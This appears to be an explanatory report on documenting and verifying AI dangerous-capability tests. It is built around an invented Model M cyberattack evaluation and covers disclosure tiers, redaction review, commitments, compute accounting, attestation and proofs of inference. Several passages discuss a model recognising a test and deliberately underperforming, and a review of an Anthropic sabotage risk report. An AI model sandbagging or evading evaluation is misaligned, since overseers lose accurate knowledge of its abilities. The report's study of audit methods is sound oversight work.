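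In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of general guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It overlaps with STREAM's criteria on building tests and reporting scores but isn't specific to chemical and biological risks. Several governments' AI institutes have also agreed on a shorter list of what evaluators should explain: the purpose of a test, its method, the exact configuration of the model, and the uncertainty and limitations of the result. The list appears in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

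These proposals share most of the same basic fields. They differ mainly in whether they start from a test, a claim or the people doing the testing, and a good report needs to cover all three.

### A complete record for Model M

In earlier examples, the invented Model M solved 31 of the 200 cyberattack tasks. Suppose that it solved 24 instead. A complete record of the test could look like this, with every entry invented:

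| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M succeeds on fewer than 20% of these 200 cyberattack tasks |
| Exact version | M-1.0, identical to the released version |
| Safeguards | Content filters off; the model refused 3 tasks, which count as failures |
| Tools and settings | Command line and standard hacking tools; highest reasoning setting; 4 hours per attempt |
| Attempts | Three per task; one success is enough |
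| Grader | A program looks for a hidden code that only a successful attack reveals; two engineers checked all 24 successes and 50 of the failures |
| Result | 24 of 200, or 12%; 95% Wilson interval 8% to 17% |
| Baseline | Professional security testers solved 45 of 60 tasks chosen at random |
| Known uncertainty | In 17 of the failed tasks, the model wrote that it might be in a test |
| What would overturn the claim | 40 or more successes, in a repeat of the test or after corrections to the grading |
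| Fixed before the first run | The tasks, the 20% threshold, the number of attempts and the grading rule |
| Who may see the evidence | The record is public; the tasks and the logs of each attempt are confidential |

A record like this is detailed enough if two competent teams would run essentially the same test from it.

The result includes a Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage. With a success rate p of 0.12, a number of tasks n of 200, and z equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

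(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give 7.5% to 16.5%. The two methods differ more when successes are rare. If Model M had failed every task, the simple method would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

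The interval matters when a reader wants to generalise to similar cyberattack tasks. With 28 successes or fewer, the whole interval stays below the 20% threshold. With 29 to 39 successes, the claim about these 200 tasks would still be true, but the developer couldn't be confident that the model would stay below 20% on a new set. The interval doesn't account for grading errors or a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

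The effect of poor elicitation can far exceed this statistical uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine choices a tester makes, such as the reasoning setting and the tools. If each choice preserves 95% of a model's ability, and the effects multiply, the test captures only 63% of that ability. For Model M, a score of 12% would then correspond to about 19% under the best conditions, just below the threshold. If each choice preserves only 90%, the corresponding score is about 31%. These figures are only illustrative because real settings interact, but they show why "we tested the model thoroughly" is not an adequate description.

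The row on safeguards prevents another misreading. Suppose the developer had left its safeguards on and the model had refused 80 of the tasks. The result could still be 24 of 200, but the model would have solved 24 of the 120 tasks it attempted, or 20%. A user who found a way around the refusals might then have a model at the danger threshold. The developer can claim separately that its safeguards work and give that claim its own entry in the inventory. That claim would be harder to check, because there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

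The exact version matters because developers often keep training a model after they start to test it. Some companies already report which version they tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran the final rounds of biological risk tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

The record would also include any overlap between the tasks and the training data, but this would matter less here than for most benchmarks. Memorised answers make a model look more capable, so they can mislead when a company advertises a high score. Here the developer claims a low score, and memorised answers would only make that claim harder to meet.

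An auditor can use the row on what would overturn the claim to search for particular errors instead of doing a general check. For example, the claim about Model M fails if at least 16 of the model's 176 recorded failures were really successes.

Like clinical researchers, developers should write this row before they see the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for documenting AI systems in high-stakes fields, reports an average score of 0.92 in a test of its own system, but it had set no minimum for each part of the test. It acknowledges that with a minimum of 0.80, the system would have failed on two parts, including its description of limitations.

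### When a complete report describes a poor test

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a system card can meet their STREAM standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a technical fault made 90 of Model M's 200 tasks impossible. The model would then have solved 24 of the 110 workable tasks, or 22%, and every entry in the record could still be accurate.

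They reply that a complete report helps reviewers notice such flaws. Here the baseline would help them notice, because security testers would be very unlikely to solve 45 of 60 randomly chosen tasks if almost half of all the tasks were impossible. In a real example, the virology test, Reed and colleagues could explain why o3 and o1 had the same score partly because OpenAI's card named the format.

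Some flaws don't leave this kind of trace. The 200 tasks might all be short exercises on a single computer, while a real attacker may spend weeks moving through a company's network. The test would then lack validity, meaning that it wouldn't measure what its users think it measures. Even if people and models both took it under perfect conditions, the scores would be weak evidence about real attacks.

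STREAM asks developers to justify why a test suits the danger in question and to mention major limitations, but someone who understands cyberattacks has to read the tasks and decide whether the justification is convincing. Gringras and Salahshoor also treat reporting and test design separately, offering a 13-item reporting checklist for authors and referring to another team's review of 445 benchmarks for advice on designing valid tests. An audit report should likewise give one conclusion on whether the developer described the test accurately and another on whether the test was good enough to support the claim.

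A complete record also can't rule out that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have developers list this as an uncertainty in the scope statement. Listing it doesn't remove the problem, but can help a reader judge its size. In the Model M record, the model mentioned a possible test in 17 of the tasks it failed. If it failed all 17 on purpose, its true result could be 41, above the limit. The developer would have to examine those 17 tasks before relying on the claim. Counting these mentions misses any task in which the model recognised the test without saying so, and nobody can tell from the logs how many such tasks there were.

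Developers may also leave long forms mostly blank. Reuel and colleagues note that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have not caught on widely, partly because they repeat work already done for system cards. The typical benchmark in their database had only about 11% of the recommended documentation. The number of competing forms also makes adoption harder. *EvalCards* (2025), for instance, is a different proposal from Evaluation Cards.

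One answer is to keep the form short. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full claim inventory would take several hours. Either seems like little work for a company that has just spent months building and testing a model. The experience of medical journals suggests that someone should also be responsible for returning incomplete reports.

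Testing programs already record many of the test settings, so developers could export them instead of retyping them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared format and a public database of more than 22,000 results translated from 31 other formats. Evaluation Cards use this database and can present the same information at two levels of detail. A researcher sees a list of the missing settings, while a policymaker sees a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

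Automation works best for facts that a computer already logs. For Model M, a program could fill in the version, settings, number of attempts and score. Developers would still have to explain why 20% is a sensible threshold and say what result would overturn the claim. These are the parts most often missing. None of the three system cards from 2025 specified what would disprove its conclusions, and none of the 635 benchmarks in the Evaluation Cards database had a link to a plan registered in advance.

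## Who should see which part of a report?

The developer of the invented Model M could publish its whole test record at little risk, but not the 200 tasks or the logs of each attempt. The logs contain working attacks that a criminal could copy. Other companies might train their models on published tasks, which would spoil the test. Some reports also contain trade secrets, such as the developer's training methods.

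Complete secrecy fails because it leaves readers with only the company's word. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body, that rising carbon dioxide could cause serious environmental damage worldwide. In 1980 the trade body published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after its own task force had heard another warning. Readers could not compare the booklet with what the task force had heard.

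Outside checks are rare even in research on AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a sample this small is compatible with up to 28% of papers citing such a check.

Several proposals would give different groups of readers different parts of a report. They differ on who decides what is sensitive and on what happens to a claim when its evidence stays hidden.

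### Weakening a claim to fit the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors assign every safety claim in a conference paper to one of three disclosure tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Test questions, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for repeating the test | The full weight of an ordinary scientific result |
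| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary with reasons for each redaction | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why neither of the other tiers is possible | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The restricted tier makes secrecy costly. Authors may keep their evidence from everyone, but they must then reduce the claim to what the accessible evidence supports, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". For Model M, the developer could write one of three things:

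- **Public:** "Model M succeeds on fewer than 20% of these 200 tasks, and anyone can repeat the test."
- **Controlled:** "Model M succeeds on fewer than 20% of these 200 tasks. A confidential panel examined the tasks and logs and supports this conclusion for version M-1.0."
- **Restricted:** "We tested Model M on cyberattack tasks. No outsider has examined the results, and we do not rely on them to justify its release."

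A developer with excellent evidence that it really cannot share would have to claim less than it knows, so readers would lose some information. But readers can't distinguish that developer from one with poor evidence, so an exception for the first would also benefit the second.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with the three claims in their invented example. The most important, about the 2,400 weapons questions, goes to the controlled tier. The panel supports it within its stated scope but publishes three caveats: tools were missing, the model may have recognised the test, and the automatic grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 questions. The disagreement could matter a lot, since the same rate across all 2,400 questions would affect 192 answers. The second claim, about refusals on a public set of questions, goes to the public tier. The third,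 that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents, is included only as background because no outsider can review the monitoring data.

Developers have a reason to over-classify, because a "sensitive" label can hide an embarrassing result as well as a dangerous one. Under this proposal, ordinary reviewers check that each tier suits the claim, and the panel can move controlled material to the public tier if it isn't sensitive. Authors who refuse can make only a weaker claim, and the conference rejects papers whose authors requested controlled review in bad faith. The panel's power matters most at the border between the public and controlled tiers, because a developer who chooses controlled review for harmless material keeps a strong claim while showing the evidence to far fewer people.

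### Can a confidential panel be trusted?

The panel would have five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. They would mainly be staff of government AI safety institutes and academics without recent funding from a frontier developer. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with any of the authors in the past five years. Panel members would read the material in a secure system that logs their access and could not keep copies.

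These rules reduce the risk of capture, where reviewers come to favour the companies they review, but they also shrink the pool of available experts. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider that pool small even without such rules, and partly tied to those companies. As a partial remedy, they would spread the reviews across several institutions and let the conference choose which one handles each paper, so that authors can't pick the most lenient.

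Leaks are another reason to keep panels small. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 7% with seven readers (1 − 0.99^7) and 63% with a hundred.

Confidential review is also slow. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect each paper to take 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time and would limit the first trial to five papers per conference. They allow a single reviewer for harmless material such as ordinary proprietary test questions. Model M would need the full panel because its test covers cyberattacks.

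### A ladder of access and a scale of duties

Navaie's code for AI safety research has four levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** the code, the testing software, overall results, a summary of the uncertainties and whatever data the law allows
- **Public with redactions:** the same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks
- **Controlled access:** sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders who try to repeat the result or break it
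- **Delayed release:** the authors announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then publish it once the risk has fallen

The code combines this ladder with duties that depend on how a claim will be used. In exploratory work, researchers need only label their conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If a claim guides further research, they must also plan the analysis in advance, report failures and help others repeat the work. A claim that some method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent replication or an adversarial test. Claims that justify releasing a model or inform government decisions must normally meet the whole code.

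The reporting requirements for a score can therefore depend on how it is used. If a researcher used Model M's 24 successes out of 200 to compare two training methods, an analysis plan and a replication package might be enough. When the developer uses the same score to justify releasing the model, the score also needs an independent check.

Vishwarupe and colleagues match a claim to the evidence that reviewers can access, while Navaie bases the required evidence on how the claim will be used. Navaie's code also tells researchers to match their claims to their support, but it allows documented exceptions for dangerous information, and delaying the evidence doesn't automatically weaken the claim. A developer might release Model M now and the evidence for its claims in two years. Combining the two designs would close this gap. The use of a claim would determine what evidence it needs, and a developer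 that couldn't show that evidence to anyone couldn't use the claim that way.

Navaie has the more detailed answer to over-classification. A committee must approve each restriction in writing. It records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access could prevent it. It also records which level of the ladder applies and when to reconsider the decision. A public log lists the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone can challenge the decision before a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

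The review date is especially useful because a restriction without one can easily become permanent. The committee is less independent than it could be, since the lead researcher sits on it. At a company, the internal safety team can also replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, although important safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

Both designs are still proposals. Navaie tried the code's scoring system on eight papers, which indicates that people can apply it but doesn't show that it improves research.

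### An earlier plan without a public tier

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) proposed that governments receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about how a developer built its model. The plan had no separate tier for the public.

An appendix sorts cybersecurity information this way. Lists of training data, hardware and data-centre locations go only to governments. Test results and evidence that a model can find or exploit security flaws go to governments, the experts and other developers, so Model M's competitors would learn its score.

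Sharing reports with competitors is useful because a weakness in one company's model may exist in another's. The 2026 designs mostly leave out this advantage. To encourage participation, only developers that contributed information would receive any, and reports to competitors could omit the reporting company's name. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that safety information and trade secrets overlap. For example, a new method for making a model refuse dangerous requests might be both.

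When the proposal was written, a US executive order required developers to report test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the state laws that followed start from documents that companies publish.

### What if developers leave the reviewed channel?

If a conference rejects a paper, the developer can still make the same claim in a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to share evidence even in confidence. This reply is more convincing for research papers than for model releases, because companies already rely on system cards that no journal or conference has reviewed to sell their models.

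Navaie describes a related problem in which only one company accepts strict checks and bears the burden while its competitors move faster. Conferences, funders and regulators could instead impose the same rules on everyone. Navaie suggests, for example, that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important claims.

A legal duty to report would make it harder for developers to leave a reporting scheme, but Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may test less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. They suggest protecting developers from some of the legal liability that reporting creates, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Requiring specific tests would also help, because developers could no longer avoid a bad result by choosing not to run the test.

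### Sorting the Model M record

The table applies these ideas to Model M. It includes the main entries in the public record, the evidence behind them and a few further invented items.

| Item | Who may see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, version, safeguards, settings, number of attempts, result and human baseline | The public | Readers need these to judge the claim, and they give an attacker little help |
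| Three sample tasks that are not in the test | The public | They show the kind and difficulty of the tasks without spoiling the test |
| The 200 tasks and the grading program | An auditor and the regulator | Other developers could train on them |
| Logs of up to 600 attempts | An auditor; the regulator on request | They contain working attacks |
| The 17 passages in which the model wrote that it might be in a test | The public, with attack details redacted | They suggest that the score may be too low |
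| An unknown flaw in commercial software that the model found during the test | The software's maker and the auditor now; the public after a fix | Early publication would expose the software's users |
| The model's weights | The developer; an auditor may run the model but not copy it | A thief could run the model without safeguards |
| Classified government advice behind the 20% threshold | The developer and the government | The law forbids wider disclosure |

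An auditor can check the score without the classified advice, so keeping the advice secret doesn't weaken the claim about the score. But the developer might also claim that 20% is a safe limit. If that claim depends on the advice and no independent reviewer may read the advice, the claim belongs in the restricted tier. The developer would then need other evidence before using the claim to justify the release.

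### The case for publishing more

Much of what readers need is already in the public rows, which supports the view that developers should simply publish more. Journalists, academics and users often notice harms before regulators do. Competitors already know many of the facts that companies withhold, so publishing them would do those companies little harm. A general description of a risk rarely helps an attacker, particularly if someone has demonstrated the same risk in another model.

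Current transparency practices may serve the public less well than they serve AI builders and policymakers. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. 28% of the users felt that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey covered AI tools in general, not safety reports, and the sample was not random.

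Most users would probably get more from a short, accurate summary than from a longer report, with the full record available to anyone who wants to check it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the new information in Anthropic's August 2026 report but complained of having another 186 pages to read.

The argument for openness is strongest when it requires whoever withholds information to justify doing so. Vishwarupe and colleagues make publication the default, so authors must explain each exception. Under this rule, Model M's tasks and logs would still be confidential, but the developer couldn't withhold the number of attempts merely because nobody had asked for it.

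### Linking the public and confidential versions

Dividing a report can make the public part misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose Model M's developer published the score of 24 out of 200 but redacted the 17 passages about being in a test. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the true score might be 41.

Numbering the evidence makes such omissions easier to find. Vishwarupe and colleagues number the claims in their example, and a developer could number the confidential items too. The public report would then read "Model M solved 24 of the 200 tasks (items 3 and 4)", where item 3 is the set of tasks and item 4 is the logs. An auditor could trace each sentence to its evidence, then look for confidential items that the public report never cites. Numbering might also have helped with the example itself. According to its scope statement, nobody estimated the grader's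 error rate, yet the panel writes that the authors had acknowledged the 8% disagreement.

Each redaction also needs a reason, as California's law already requires for the documents it covers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds, but does not rule out others. The company promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

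A short label such as "public safety" isn't enough to judge whether a redaction is fair, so someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions has to judge it. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to state publicly whether they agree with the reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions balance the company's interests with the public's, and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the report. If Model M's developer had redacted the 17 passages, a reviewer should object that they matter to such a disagreement, even without quoting them.

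For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. The public version had five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have included operational security. It concluded that revealing the five passages would not have greatly improved the public's understanding, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

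Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". The company's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or the trust that oversees it decides whether a report qualifies. Employees who read the unredacted version can object, but readers outside the company can't tell whether an objection was warranted.

Redaction rules also cover only what a developer puts in the report, so a report with no redactions can still leave readers unable to check it. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included information that it had shared only in private correspondence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a section of another Anthropic report. That section had no specific redactions to assess but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests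 and monitoring.

Vague wording has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. An outsider can read such a sentence in full and still be unable to establish whether the company kept its promise.

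Even thezvi's favourable view of the August report depended on presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer can't test that presumption by comparing the public and private versions if both omit the worst.

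## How can an auditor tell that the evidence is complete and unaltered?

Comparing the public and confidential versions of a report also can't reveal evidence that the developer altered before writing either one. For the invented test of Model M, with 24 recorded successes and 176 recorded failures, the auditor has four things to find out:

- whether anyone changed the record after the test
- whether anything is missing from it
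- whether the developer tested the same model that customers use
- whether the test gives the stated result when someone runs it again

Changes are cheap to detect, but omissions are much harder.

### Was the record changed?

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, fixed in advance, that later shows whether anyone changed the file. For Model M it would work like this:

1. The developer adds a long random number to each file, such as the set of tasks, the grading program or the log of an attempt.
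2. It puts each file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits.
3. It gives these fingerprints to the auditor or publishes them, and keeps the files secret.
4. Later, it hands over the files and the random numbers. The auditor calculates the fingerprints again and compares them.

Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents of short files. Without it, anyone could discover a committed score by hashing every number from 0 to 200 until one matched. The method assumes that nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint, and nobody has done so for standard functions such as SHA-256.

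Model M's test produced up to 600 logs. The developer can combine their fingerprints in pairs and repeat the process with the results until one fingerprint is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To show that a particular log belongs to the record, the developer needs only that log and at most ten other fingerprints. The auditor and the regulator can also compare the final fingerprint to confirm that they received the same logs.

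A commitment is useful only if outsiders know when the developer made it, so the developer can enter it in an append-only log run by someone else. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entries before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint, and anyone who had saved a recent one would notice. This assumes that the operator shows everyone the same log, which outsiders can check by comparing copies. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

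*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate value in a language model's calculation. This took only 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

Commitments can also keep graders from being influenced. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a system in which the parties commit to their results before anyone reveals them. In its pilot study, AI judges changed some of their scores once they were no longer blind. Model M's developer could similarly commit to its grades and reveal them only after the auditor's engineers have graded the same logs.

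Matching fingerprints don't show that the original records were accurate, though. If the developer marked a successful attack as a failure before making the commitment, the fingerprints will still match.

### Is anything missing?

Sampling can find wrong entries. Five wrongly graded failures would raise Model M's true score from 24 to 29. That is the lowest score at which the 95% interval extends past the 20% threshold, so the material error is five.

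Suppose the auditor regrades 79 of the 176 failures, chosen at random, and leaves 97 alone. The sample misses all five errors only if all five are among the 97. The chance of this is:

(97/176) × (96/175) × (95/174) × (94/173) × (93/172) = 4.8%

Regrading 79 failures therefore gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five errors. The developer's own engineers checked only 50 failures, which would miss all five errors about 18% of the time. It would take 16 errors to overturn the narrower claim about these 200 tasks, so regrading 29 failures would be enough to test it.

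An auditor can't use this kind of sample to find a run that the developer left off the list. Suppose the developer ran the whole test twice, scored 24 and 41, and recorded only the first run. The auditor could regrade all 176 failures and find every grade correct without learning anything about the second run.

Commitments made before testing narrow this gap. Before the first run, the developer would log fingerprints of the tasks, the grading program, the model and the rules. The developer would then add a numbered entry when each run started and another when it finished or was abandoned. If the log showed two runs and the report mentioned one, the auditor could ask for the other.

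Unlisted runs can also matter less if the auditor chooses the test items after the developer has committed to the model's weights, as in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). If Model M's auditor had drawn the 200 tasks from a private collection after that commitment, the developer could not have used earlier runs to choose easy or hard tasks, or to adjust the model to them.

The developer might still run the final test without logging it. To look for such runs, the auditor needs records of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues include in the non-public information that auditors should see. The auditor finds out how many chips the developer had and for how long, subtracts the computing power used for the work the developer listed, and investigates what is left. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium in a similar way.

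In this invented example, the developer runs all its safety tests on 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) over 14 days. Model M's 600 attempts use an average of five GPU-hours each.

| Computing power | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 64 GPUs for 14 days | 21,504 |
| Model M's listed cyberattack test | − 3,000 |
| Other listed tests | − 12,400 |
| Recorded idle time and repairs | − 2,950 |
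| Unexplained | 3,154 |

The unexplained amount is slightly more than one complete test would need. It could come from a hidden run, a crashed job or a poor estimate of idle time, but the developer should be able to explain it.

This works only because the testing chips have their own account. If the developer had 100,000 GPUs in total, those would provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in the same two weeks. A 1% uncertainty in that figure would be 336,000 GPU-hours, enough for 112 complete tests of Model M. Company-wide totals are much better at revealing a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, would take about 70 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

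An account of computing use depends on the auditor knowing about every relevant chip and getting the records from someone other than the testing team, such as a cloud provider. Nobody seems to have published the cost or accuracy of such an account at a frontier developer. For now, auditors can probably best use one to find questions to ask.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A fingerprint of the weights identifies a file, but doesn't show which file a company's servers are running. The company could attach a signed statement to every answer saying which weights produced it, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this statement comes from the party whose honesty is in question.

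Secure hardware can provide more independent evidence. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip measures the software loaded into this area and signs the measurement with a built-in key. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to connect a test, its result and the model that customers later use:

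1. The chip signs a measurement of the software in the sealed area. The developer and the auditor check it against the chip maker's public key.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test and grading code. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The software runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that ties this result to fingerprints of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.
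5. When customers use the model, another sealed area compares its fingerprint with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.

The first four steps show which model produced the result. The auditor needs the fifth to learn anything about the model in use, so the company would also have to serve customers from secure hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens (word pieces) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, compared with $2.61 for the same compressed model outside the sealed area and $0.12 on the GPU. The protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a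 GPU.

If each of Model M's 600 attempts used 100,000 tokens, the test would cost about $3,500 at the prototype's price. That is affordable, but one such machine would need more than a year to finish. Compression also lowered the prototype model's accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an attested score for a compressed Model M would not be a score for the original.

Newer hardware should remove much of this difficulty. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues could not have used several GPUs together in this way, as a large model requires. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between several GPUs. Each GPU releases its session keys only after an outside party has validated the attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an attestation time of about 1.2 seconds for a machine with an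 Nvidia H200 GPU.

According to Song, all of this requires the auditor to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaks. Song also notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that users could choose which attestation to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that this makes leaks more likely, since a flaw in any one system could expose the weights or the test.

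### Comparing the answers

An auditor can also compare the answers customers get with those of the tested model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test in which the auditor assumes that the service and the claimed model give each possible answer with the same probability, then looks for evidence against this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers one such test for an auditor who can run the claimed model locally.

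Honest companies complicate the comparison, because they may change how random the answers are or add their own instructions to each request. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such changes:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and collects the answers.
2. Using its own copy of the claimed model, the auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
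3. The auditor adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the answers are, on average, as surprising as they should be. This removes most effects that change all the answers together.
4. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the count with what honest settings can produce.

The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and the method also took two to eight minutes of GPU time. TokenRhythm tested the method on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a service used another model for 10% of its answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the method essentially never detected it.

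That last result matters for Model M because a later version with slightly more training might write very similar text and still be better at cyberattacks. An alarm would therefore be good evidence that the models differ, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that they are the same.

### Does the test give the same result again?

The most direct way to check a score is to repeat the test, but two runs rarely give the same result, even if nobody has altered the evidence, because a model's output is partly random. If Model M averages 24 successes in 200 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of at most √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or 4.6 tasks. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most 6.5 tasks, so two scores could differ by up to about 13 tasks through ordinary chance. The auditor should decide before the rerun how large a difference would need an explanation.

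Two runs with the same random choices can still differ. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that rounding errors in ordinary AI calculations depend on the software and on how many requests the chip handles together. If these errors change one token, every token after it can change too.

The auditor can check the record by running the recorded text through the model again and comparing the internal values with those from the original run. MATS, a research and training programme in AI alignment, describes a method called Activation-DiFR that stores those values as compact fingerprints. With only two output tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

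### Proving a score without showing the model

Rerunning a test normally requires access to the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can instead show that a committed model produced a stated result without revealing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to performance and fairness scores. The newer systems differ in detail but share the same basic idea:

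1. The developer turns the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, with exact rules for rounding.
2. It commits to the weights and to the intermediate values of the calculation.
3. It expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. If any step is wrong, at least one pair of polynomials that should be equal will differ.
4. The auditor, or a hash function acting as a source of random numbers, picks random points at which to compare them. Different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false calculation almost certainly fails.

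The zero-knowledge part disguises the values exchanged in these steps, so that the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

Liang and colleagues apply this to an audit. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then picks the test items. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, they estimate that a proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. They got the first figure by adding measurements and estimates for separate parts of the calculation, rather than by timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes roughly two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer does this only once for each version.

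FlashProve, Anthropic's open-source prototype, is the largest demonstration of provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says it is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 16.15 billion. A single H100 chip can process about 111 tokens a second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof confirms only the token after the window. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the resources of running the model normally.

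Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Overall, proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

The people who built these systems reported most of the speeds themselves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran one of the systems on a 0.27-billion-parameter model and reached 89% of its reported speed, which suggests that the report was realistic for at least that system.

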